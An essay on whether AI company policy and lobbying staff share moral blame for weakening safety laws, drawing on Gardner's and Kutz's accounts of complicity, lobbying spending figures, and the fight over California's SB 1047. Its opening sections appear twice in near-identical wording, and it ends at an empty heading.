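# The moral responsibility of AI company policy and lobbying staff for weakening safety regulation

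## What do AI companies' policy staff do, and when does a person share blame for what others do?

AI companies employ policy staff to deal with governments, including heads of government affairs, in-house lobbyists, policy researchers and the executives who direct them. Much of their work is lobbying, which means trying to influence lawmakers or officials on behalf of an employer or client, directly or through others. Legislators in the United States and Europe have proposed laws to make advanced AI safer, and policy staff have often worked to weaken or stop them. Critics say these employees will share the blame if an AI system does serious harm that a stronger law would have prevented. Defenders answer that opposing bills is a normal part of democratic politics, and that some of the bills were bad. Both sides rely on a view about when a person is responsible for what others do, and philosophers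 disagree about that.

In an invented but ordinary case, Ruth is a policy manager at a company that trains frontier models, meaning AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A state senator introduces a bill that would make developers test such models for catastrophic risks before release. Ruth's boss asks her for a letter of opposition, and she spends two days on it. She writes that the company shares the senator's aims, but that the testing standard is too vague to follow, start-ups will leave the state, and Congress should handle the matter. A lawyer trims the draft and a vice-president signs it. A trade association, a body that companies fund to lobby in its own name for their shared interests, sends a similar letter. The bill fails. Eighteen months later, a different company releases a model without running the tests, and patients die when a criminal uses it to shut down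 a hospital network's computers.

Real companies sent similar letters about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Ruth did not work on the model or vote on the bill. Whether she shares any blame depends on details the story leaves open, such as whether anyone read the letter, whether she believed it, what she knew about the risk, and whether the bill would have worked.

### The job

Writing letters is a small part of the job. Policy staff read new bills, tell executives which ones matter and recommend a position. They draft amendments, often in the exact words they want a legislator to adopt, and meet legislators and their aides to argue for them. They testify at hearings or prepare the executive who does. When an agency is writing rules, they file comments. They also sit on trade association committees, where rival companies agree on a shared position.

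OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* lists direct lobbying alongside memberships of outside organisations, partnerships with governments and labour unions, and political action committees. It describes the lobbying as giving policymakers "insight into AI and its societal impacts". That description is partly fair, because a legislator with no engineer on staff needs somebody to explain how developers test a model, but the people explaining it also have their own aims. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in the second quarter of 2026 to discuss subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

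Many of these staff come from politics. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported three hires for OpenAI's work in the states. One had been chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and then ran Amazon's public policy in New York. Another was a Republican who had worked for the speaker of the Georgia House and then for Meta. The third was a cybersecurity specialist.

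"Lobbying against safety regulation" covers several different aims:

- Opposing a law means asking legislators to reject it, as Ruth did.
- Weakening it leaves the bill alive but takes out the part that binds. An amendment might replace compulsory tests with a duty to publish a testing policy.
- Delaying it means a later start date, or a study first. AI models change so much within a year that a two-year delay can come close to a defeat.
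- Moving it to another level of government usually means federal preemption, a US federal rule that overrides or blocks state law on the same matter. This was a dominant lobbying subject in Washington in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). If Congress then passes an equally strong law, the public loses little. If Congress passes nothing, the effect is repeal.
- Improving it means correcting a definition that catches the wrong systems, closing a loophole, or cutting a cost that buys no safety.

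OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, promotes what he calls "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar rules until these amount to a national standard.

A senator and a company will often disagree about whether an amendment weakens a bill or repairs it, and either may be right. Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* accepts that industry should have "a seat at the table" and can help make rules less burdensome. The group, which campaigned for mandatory safety rules, objected to lobbying against any guardrail at all, and thought the big technology companies were in practice doing this. That is too sweeping a description of the whole industry in 2026. Curi credits OpenAI with successfully influencing the AI transparency laws that California and New York passed, which at least means the company was doing something other than blanket opposition, but does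 not settle whether its influence made the laws stronger or weaker.

### How much companies spend

US companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), adds up the filings of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. In the latest filings, which cover July to September 2026, the three companies together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Older technology companies spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined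 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of the year, more than one for every two members of Congress.

Company totals include lobbying unrelated to AI. The closest available ​figure for AI alone is in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, which puts Washington lobbyists' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million for 2025.

In Brussels, organisations declare their lobbying budgets in the EU Transparency Register, and campaign groups compile the entries. LobbyControl (2026) counted 173 companies and industry associations that each declare €1 million a year or more, for a total of €381.75 million. Large technology companies account for €73 million of this, more than any other sector, according to Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending*. Meta leads with €10 million. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU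 considers easing digital rules* summarises a broader count from 2025, which put the tech industry at €151 million a year and 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023. Companies declared 146 meetings with the European Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025, often about AI rules. Euronews (2025) lists the trade association DigitalEurope among the ten biggest spenders. Many of the large technology companies belong to it, so they lobby both directly and through the association.

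These numbers show that the lobbying effort is large and growing. They are a poor guide to whether it supports or opposes safety regulation, because filings don't separate money spent supporting a safety bill from money spent fighting one, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. The federal totals also exclude state lobbying, so they would not include Ruth's letter to a state legislature.

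### What complicity is

Complicity means sharing blame for a wrong that someone else carries out. The person or body that carries it out is the principal wrongdoer, and the one who shares the blame is the accomplice. Most accounts require a wrong by someone else, a contribution to it, and a guilty state of mind. That state of mind is usually knowledge or culpable ignorance, which means not knowing something one ought to have found out.

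Each condition can fail for Ruth. If the hospital attack had been an unforeseeable accident, nobody would have committed a wrong for her to share in. If no legislator paid attention to her letter, it is hard to say what she contributed. And if she had good reason to think the tests useless, she lacked the guilty state of mind. Criminal law is divided on what that state of mind must be. In Britain an accomplice need only know that the act will tend to help the crime, while the dominant rule in the United States requires that helping it be the accomplice's purpose. Hardly any policy employee wants a hospital to be attacked, so almost none would be accomplices to the harm itself under the American standard. A charge of moral complicity in it therefore has to rest on knowledge, or on recklessness about a risk they understood.

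Philosophers have had the most trouble with the condition of contribution. Lobbying campaigns have many members, and usually nobody can tell whose effort changed a vote.

### Gardner: an accomplice must make a difference

The Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner held that complicity requires causation. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argued that principals and accomplices both change what happens in the world, and that accomplices do so through principals. Someone who pays a hitman causes a death, but only the hitman kills, because a person cannot kill through someone else's killing. The client is therefore responsible for procuring the murder and the hitman for committing it. Gardner counted enabling a wrong, and in some cases merely failing to prevent one, as ways of contributing to it.

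Help can meet this requirement even if the crime would have happened without it. Suppose I lend a burglar tools that make the job easier, though the burglar would have got in without them. On Gardner's account, I am still an accomplice, because the tools helped with this burglary. But Gardner wrote that an attempt to help that has no effect on the principal "may still be wrongful but it is not complicity".

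Gardner also considered the arms dealer who pleads that somebody else would have sold the weapons anyway. Policy staff can similarly say that the company would have found another person to write the letter. Gardner answered that the dealer can use the wrongs others would have committed as a justification only if he dealt in order to avoid them. A lobbyist can therefore at least offer the argument if they took the job to keep out someone more ruthless, but not if they took it for the salary, even if the replacement really would have been worse.

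### Kutz: taking part is enough

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law at Berkeley, had defended a rival view in the book *Complicity* (2000). Its central idea is the participatory intention, which is a person's intention to do their part in something a group is doing together. If you buy the cheese for our picnic and I buy the wine, each of us is acting for the sake of the picnic, and each can say afterwards that "we" had one. Kutz thought that the same holds for wrongs, and that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*).

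Kutz's best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that a single crew might have had no effect on the number of dead. Yet Levine writes in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that we would think something was wrong with an airman who, for that reason, did not care what had happened. In another example, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. In a third, Miriam has pacifist leanings but works in a university laboratory on defence-funded research that is likely to have uses in weapons. Kutz held both responsible. Miriam's work makes sense only as part of the larger project, even though she may say that she only works in the lab.

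Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replied to Gardner with a case similar to policy work. After the attacks of September 2001, lawyers in the US government wrote memoranda arguing that the laws against torture did not prohibit harsh interrogation. The lawyers did not set the policy, and much of the abuse would probably have happened without them. They said they had only supplied neutral legal information. Kutz thought the memoranda were too one-sided for that to be true, and that the lawyers were complicit because their advice could have made a difference, whether or not it did.

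Like the lawyers, Ruth writes documents that make it easier for powerful people to do what they already want to do. But the parallel is limited, because the lawyers were helping officials get round an existing criminal law against torture, while Ruth is arguing about what the law should be, at a stage when her company has no duty to run the tests. Kutz also acknowledged that concern for free expression is a reason to shield some speech that encourages wrongdoing.

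### A campaign that fails

The two accounts agree about a lobbyist who succeeds but disagree about one whose lobbying has no effect. Kutz's argument here relies on an Alabama case of 1894, in which a judge named Tally sent a telegram to stop a warning from reaching a man whom Tally's brothers-in-law were hunting. Kutz imagined that a broken wire had stopped Tally's telegram and the killers had found their victim anyway. Tally would have done the same thing with the same intent, and Kutz saw no reason to blame him less because the wire broke.

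The table shows how both accounts apply to Ruth if, for the sake of argument, the harm was a wrong, she understood the risk, and the campaign against the bill counts as part of a joint wrong on Kutz's view.

| What happened | Gardner | Kutz |
|---|---|---|
| Her letter swayed legislators and the bill failed | Complicit | Complicit |
| Her letter helped, but the bill would have failed anyway | Complicit | Complicit |
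| Legislators ignored her letter, and others in the campaign defeated the bill | Not complicit, though the attempt may be wrong | Complicit, as a member of the campaign |
| The bill passed, a developer broke the law, and the harm followed | Not complicit, though the attempt may be wrong | Complicit, like Tally with the broken wire |
| The bill passed and no harm followed | Not complicit, though the attempt may be wrong | At most an attempt at complicity |

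Gardner's view has the advantage that people share blame only for harms they contributed to. But it is hard to apply in politics, because Ruth's complicity would depend on whether an aide read past her first paragraph, and she may never learn that. Kutz avoids this problem, but his view depends heavily on how we describe the project she joined. She has taken part in nothing wrong if the project is "stopping a badly drafted bill", but perhaps she has if it is "keeping our industry free of safety tests". Pauer-Studer presses this objection, arguing that people under accusation choose the kindest description of what they were doing, and that many can believe it without psychological strain. Kutz's appeal to what Miriam can plausibly think about herself therefore gives too little protection against self-deception. Pauer-Studer would instead ask whether an employee's innocent account of the job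 is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation that defines it. A lobbyist who claims only to inform legislators would fail that test if the job's success is measured by the number of bills stopped.

For policy staff I think the sensible course is to use both.

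## What do AI companies' policy staff do, and when does a person share blame for what others do?

AI companies' policy staff deal with governments. They include heads of government affairs, in-house lobbyists, policy researchers and the executives who direct them. Much of their work is lobbying, which means trying to influence lawmakers or officials on behalf of an employer or client, directly or through others. Legislators in the United States and Europe have proposed laws to make advanced AI safer, and policy staff have often worked to weaken or stop them. Critics say these employees will share the blame if an AI system does serious harm that a stronger law would have prevented. Defenders reply that opposing bills is a normal part of democratic politics, and that some of the bills were bad. Both sides rely on a view about when one person is responsible for what others do, and philosophers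 disagree about that.

In an invented but ordinary case, Ruth is a policy manager at a company that trains frontier models, AI models at or near the most capable of their time. A state senator introduces a bill that would make developers test such models for catastrophic risks before release. Ruth's boss asks her to draft a letter opposing it, and she spends two days on it. She writes that the company shares the senator's aims, but that the testing standard is too vague to follow, start-ups will leave the state, and Congress should handle the matter instead. A lawyer trims the draft and a vice-president signs it. A trade association, a body that companies fund to lobby in its own name for their shared interests, sends a similar letter. The bill fails. Eighteen months later, a different company releases a model without running the tests the bill would have required, and patients die after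 a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital network's computers.

Real companies sent similar letters about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Ruth neither worked on the model nor voted on the bill. Whether she shares any blame depends on things the story leaves open, such as whether anyone read the letter, whether she believed it, what she knew about the risk, and whether the bill would have worked.

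### The job

Policy staff read bills as they appear, tell executives which ones matter and recommend a position. They draft amendments, often in the exact words they want a legislator to adopt, and meet legislators and their aides to argue for them. They testify at hearings, or prepare the executive who does. When an agency is writing rules, they file comments. They also write letters, though these are a small part of the job, and work through trade associations, where rival companies agree on a common position.

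OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* lists direct lobbying alongside memberships of outside organisations, partnerships with governments and labour unions, and political action committees. It describes the lobbying as giving policymakers "insight into AI and its societal impacts". That description is partly fair, because a legislator with no engineer on staff needs somebody to explain how developers test a model, but the people explaining it also want something from the legislator. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in the second quarter of 2026. The topics included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

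Many of these staff come from politics. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported three hires for OpenAI's state policy work. One had been chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and then run Amazon's public policy in New York. Another was a Republican who had worked for the speaker of the Georgia House and most recently for Meta. The third was a cybersecurity specialist.

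"Lobbying against safety regulation" covers several different aims:

- Opposing a law means asking legislators to reject it, as Ruth did.
- Weakening it leaves the bill alive but takes out the part that binds. An amendment might replace compulsory tests with a duty to publish a testing policy.
- Delaying it means a later start date, or a study first. AI models change so much within a year that a two-year delay can come close to a defeat.
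- Moving it to another level of government usually means federal preemption, a US federal rule that overrides or blocks state law on the same matter. This was a dominant lobbying subject in Washington in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). If Congress then passes an equally strong law, the public loses little. If the federal rule blocks state laws and puts nothing in their place, the effect is repeal.
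- Improving it means correcting a definition that catches the wrong systems, closing a loophole, or cutting a cost that buys no safety.

Policy can also move from the states to the national level. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, promotes what he calls "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar rules until these amount to a national standard.

A senator will often think an amendment weakens a bill when the company thinks it repairs the bill, and either may be right. Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* accepts that industry should have "a seat at the table" and can help make rules less burdensome. The group objected to lobbying against any guardrail at all, which it thought the big technology companies were in practice doing. That is too sweeping as a description of the whole industry in 2026. Curi credits OpenAI with successfully influencing the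 AI transparency laws that California and New York passed, so the company was not simply opposing all regulation, though its influence may have made the laws either stronger or weaker.

### How much companies spend

US companies must report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), adds up the filings of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. Together they spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, the latest quarter reported, which was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Older technology companies spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).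 In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists between them, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

Companies' lobbying totals include spending on issues unrelated to AI. The closest figure to an AI-only total is in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, which puts Washington lobbyists' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million for 2025.

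In Brussels, organisations declare their lobbying budgets in the EU Transparency Register, and campaign groups compile the entries. LobbyControl (2026) counted 173 companies and industry associations that each declare €1 million a year or more, for a total of €381.75 million. Large technology companies account for €73 million of this, more than any other sector, according to Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending*. Meta leads with €10 million. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* summarises a broader count from 2025, which found that the tech industry spent €151 million a year and had 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023. Companies declared 146 meetings with the European Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025, often about AI rules. Euronews (2025) lists the trade association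 DigitalEurope among the ten biggest spenders. Many of the large technology companies belong to it, so they lobby through the association as well as in their own name.

The lobbying effort is large and growing, but it is harder to tell from the totals whether it aims to strengthen or weaken regulation. Filings don't distinguish money spent supporting a safety bill from money spent opposing one, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. The totals also cover only federal lobbying, so they would not include Ruth's letter to a state legislature.

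### What complicity is

Complicity means sharing blame for a wrong that someone else commits. The person or body that commits it is the principal wrongdoer, and the one who shares the blame is the accomplice. Philosophers and lawyers usually count someone as an accomplice only if they contributed to the principal's wrong and had a guilty state of mind. That state of mind is typically knowledge or culpable ignorance, which means not knowing something one ought to have found out.

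Each condition can fail for Ruth. If an unforeseeable accident had taken down the hospital's computers, nobody would have committed a wrong for her to share in. If no legislator took notice of her letter, it is hard to say what she contributed. And if she had good reason to think the tests were useless, she lacked the guilty state of mind.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz (2007) explains in *Causeless complicity* that criminal law is divided over what state of mind makes someone an accomplice. In Britain, an accomplice need only know that the act will tend to help the crime, while the dominant rule in the United States requires that they act with the purpose of helping it. Hardly any policy employee wants a harm such as a hospital outage, so by the American standard almost none would be accomplices to the harm itself. A charge of moral complicity in it therefore has to rest on knowledge,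 or on recklessness about a risk they understood.

Philosophers have had the most trouble with the condition of contribution. Many people work on a lobbying campaign, and usually nobody can tell whose effort changed a vote.

### Gardner: an accomplice must make a difference

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), John Gardner, a legal philosopher at Oxford, argued that there is no complicity without causation. He held that principals and accomplices both change what happens in the world, but accomplices do so through principals. Someone who pays a hitman causes a death, but only the hitman kills, because a person cannot kill through someone else's killing. The client is therefore responsible for procuring a murder, and the hitman for committing it. Gardner counted enabling a wrong, and in some cases merely failing to prevent one, as ways of contributing to it.

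Help can meet this requirement even if the crime would have happened without it. Gardner counted a friend who lends a burglar tools as an accomplice if the tools made the burglary easier, even if the burglar would have got in without them. But Gardner wrote that an attempt to help that has no effect on the principal "may still be wrongful but it is not complicity".

Gardner also considered the arms dealer who pleads that somebody else would have sold the weapons anyway. He argued that the dealer can use other people's wrongs as a justification only if avoiding them was the reason for dealing. The same condition applies to policy staff who say the company would have found another person to write the letter. A lobbyist can at least offer this argument if she took the job to keep out someone more ruthless, but not if she took it for the salary, even if the replacement would have been worse.

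### Kutz: taking part is enough

Kutz had already defended a rival view in the book *Complicity* (2000). Its central idea is participatory intention, a person's intention to do their part in something a group is doing together. If one friend buys the cheese for a picnic and another buys the wine, each is acting for the sake of the picnic, and each can say afterwards that "we" had one. In the same way, Kutz thought, people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*).

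One of Kutz's examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that a single crew might not have changed the number of dead. Levine writes in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that there would still be something morally defective about an airman who therefore did not care what had happened. In an example from working life, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into making land mines. In another, Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on defence-funded research with likely uses in weapons. Kutz held both responsible. Miriam's work makes sense only as part of the larger project, even though she may say that she only works in the lab.

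*Causeless complicity* was a direct reply to Gardner, and its main example is close to policy work. After the September 2001 attacks, US government lawyers wrote memoranda arguing that the laws against torture did not prohibit harsh interrogation. The lawyers did not set the policy, and much of the abuse would probably have happened without them. They claimed in their defence that they had only supplied neutral legal information. Kutz thought the memoranda were far too one-sided to count as neutral, and held the lawyers complicit because their advice could have made a difference, whether or not it did.

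Like the lawyers, Ruth writes documents that make it easier for powerful people to do what they already want to do. But the parallel is limited, because the lawyers were helping officials evade an existing criminal law against torture. Ruth is arguing about what the law should be, at a stage when no developer has a legal duty to run the tests.

### A campaign that fails

The two philosophers would agree about a lobbyist who succeeds but would disagree about one whose lobbying has no effect. On the second kind of case, Kutz drew on an Alabama case of 1894, in which a judge named Tally sent a telegram to stop a warning from reaching a man whom Tally's brothers-in-law meant to kill. If a broken wire had stopped the telegram and the killers had found their victim anyway, Tally would have done the same thing with the same intent, and Kutz saw no good reason to excuse him because of the wire.

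The table applies both accounts to Ruth. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that the harm was a wrong, that she understood the risk, and that on Kutz's view the campaign against the bill was part of a joint wrong.

| What happened | Gardner | Kutz |
|---|---|---|
| Her letter swayed legislators and the bill failed | Complicit | Complicit |
| Her letter helped, but the bill would have failed anyway | Complicit | Complicit |
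| Legislators ignored her letter, and others in the campaign defeated the bill | Not complicit, though the attempt may be wrong | Complicit, as a member of the campaign |
| The bill passed, a developer broke the law, and the harm followed | Not complicit, though the attempt may be wrong | Complicit, like Tally with the broken wire |
| The bill passed and no harm followed | Not complicit, though the attempt may be wrong | At most an attempt at complicity |

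Gardner's view has the advantage of tying blame for a harm to having contributed to it, but it is hard to apply in politics. Ruth's complicity could depend on whether an aide read past her first paragraph, which she may never learn. Kutz's view avoids this problem but depends heavily on how one describes the project she joined. She may have taken part in something wrong if the project is "keeping our industry free of safety tests", but not if it is "stopping a badly drafted bill".

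Pauer-Studer argues that Kutz's appeal to what Miriam can plausibly think about herself is a weak guard against self-deception, because people under accusation choose the most favourable description of what they were doing, and many can easily believe it. Pauer-Studer would instead ask whether an employee's innocent account of the job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation that defines the job. A lobbyist who claims only to inform legislators would fail that test if the employer measures success by the number of bills stopped.

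### Two wrongs that policy staff might share in

Complicity needs a wrong, and critics of AI lobbying have two in mind, which they often run together.

One is the harm that the law would have prevented, here the deaths at the hospital. The principal wrongdoers are the criminal and perhaps the developer who skipped the tests. To connect Ruth with them on Gardner's account, a critic has to show that her letter helped defeat the bill, that developers would have obeyed the law, and that the tests would have made the attack less likely or less deadly. On Kutz's account, the critic doesn't have to show that her letter helped, but would still need to show that the campaign as a whole was a wrong, or led to one, and that Ruth was in a position to know it.

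The other is the corruption of lawmaking itself, when legislators decide on the basis of falsehoods or in response to money. This is wrong even if nobody dies, and whether or not the bill was any good. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that political spending on the AI industry's scale drowns out ordinary voters. Ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors, and to super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The report's evidence that the public disagrees with the industry is weaker than its evidence for the sums. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, which shows little about their views on safety testing.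 The donors were companies and rich individuals, and a policy manager might have advised on the gifts or had nothing to do with them.

An employee who lies is much more directly involved in the wrong. Gardner counted deceit among the wrongs that a person can only commit directly. If Ruth knows the bill exempts small start-ups but tells the senator it will ruin them, she is the principal wrongdoer, and the boss who asked her to say it is the accomplice.

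Opposing a bill does not by itself involve either wrong. Bills can be vague, costly or useless, and legislators who hear only from a bill's supporters will pass worse laws. If Ruth's objections were accurate, the company sent them openly under its own name, and the tests would not have helped the hospital, then there is no wrong for her to share in, even if her letter alone defeated the bill.

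## What did company staff do to California's SB 1047?

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and publish safety plans. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The California legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Private meetings leave few records, but companies also made their requests in signed letters that are now public, so their positions are fairly easy to identify. Most wanted the bill to fail, while Anthropic's staff wanted it narrowed and got roughly half of the changes they asked for.

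### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it, at a computing cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar amounts would only rise with inflation.

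The duties concerned "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included casualties or damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same would be committing a serious crime. The definition also covered other harms of comparable gravity.

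A developer had to do different things at each stage:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a copy, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.
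2. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. It had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.
3. After release, it had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours and send a signed statement of compliance every year. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor annually.

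Employees could report dangerous models to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the company could not stop or punish them. This protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.

The Attorney General could seek a penalty if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, which is about $10 million for the cheapest covered model, and up to 30% for later violations. The Attorney General could also sue for damages. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols.

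The bill also required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's rules and guidance, and called for a public computing cluster named CalCompute. The developer in Ruth's story would have broken this law by skipping the tests if its model was large enough to be covered.

### The letters against it

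The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) opposed the bill early, writing to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March on behalf of a coalition of business groups. It argued that AI safety was a federal matter and that the bill would add to a confusing mix of state rules. The bill was stricter then than in its final version, because it required developers to determine that a model was safe before they began to train it. The Senate still approved it in May by 32 votes to 1.

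The large companies then wrote in their own names. Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained in a five-page letter of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google, Meta and Microsoft all wrote at length, but LAist found that they said little about the bill's whistleblower protections. Those were among the cheapest parts of the bill to comply with, and a company would find it awkward to oppose them in public.

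Investors opposed the bill more fiercely. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders signed a letter claiming that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a long legal critique on 2 August, arguing that the bill would burden start-ups, favour closed models over open ones and violate the US Constitution by interfering with commerce between states.

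### What Anthropic asked for and got

On 23 July, Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "Support if Amended". In it, Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill only if the legislature accepted every change on a long list.

Dempsey mainly argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models might easily demand the wrong things. Dempsey therefore proposed that the state require each company to publish a safety plan, let the company decide what went in it, and punish lies about it. Under this proposal, a company would share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

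Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed the changes. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text.

| Anthropic's request | Did the final bill include it? |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator | Yes, but an existing agency took over its three main tasks |
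| Stop the state from suing before any harm, except over missing or false safety plans or an imminent catastrophe | Partly. Penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could seek a court order earlier |
| Make the quality of the safety plan count when a court judges reasonable care | Yes |
| Remove the threat of perjury charges | Yes |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing and models | Yes |
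| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No, the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Protect only direct employees who report false statements or breaches of the plan | No, though contractors' own duties became lighter |

Companies other than Anthropic also wanted these changes. Andreessen Horowitz had attacked the perjury clause, and start-ups disliked the pricing rule. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* also lists changes that helped small companies, such as the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, and a few that made the bill stronger. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports rather than only send them to the regulator. Another amendment replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with a duty of "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law based on what a sensible developer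 would have done.

The most important loss was the penalty for unsafe conduct that had not yet hurt anyone. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) attributes this change to Anthropic's suggestion. Under the amended bill, a developer that skipped its tests but caused no harm faced at worst a court order. Dempsey thought the prospect of liability would make companies careful enough, and presented it as an advantage that sceptics could ignore risks they did not believe in "at their own peril". But a sceptical company that was wrong would also endanger the public, and the threat of future liability is least likely to influence a company that doubts the risks.

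Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei thought companies like Anthropic could manage the burden, and that Congress would probably not act in time. He still worried about how the state would run the audits and about court orders being issued before any harm had occurred. His endorsement was lukewarm, and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. The next day, Silicon Republic still listed Anthropic among the opponents.

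### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI came out against the bill on the same day as Amodei's letter. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that ensuring this was the federal government's job (OpenAI, 2024). He wrote that weapons risks were a national security matter, that federal agencies had the expertise, and that every agency would end up weaker if states competed for the few available specialists. He also argued that a single national framework would help the United States compete with China, while SB 1047 might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon thought states should stick to narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

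Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's powers and the new board only to object that a state would be in charge of them. Wiener also claimed that OpenAI had acknowledged that the bill's core provisions were "reasonable and implementable", which goes further than Kwon's letter does. He agreed with Kwon's main point, that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but saw no sign that it would. He added, in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, that leaving California would not exempt a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business there.

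The amendments did not win over the business groups. On 23 August, their coalition told Assembly members that no amount of fine-tuning could repair the bill (California Chamber of Commerce, *Floor Alert*, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) repeated this to Newsom on 6 September when it asked him to veto the bill. The co-signers of that request included TechNet, the National Venture Capital Association and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta belong. The coalition did offer to support an executive order or a different bill the following year, perhaps based on federal safety standards.

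### Employees who supported the bill

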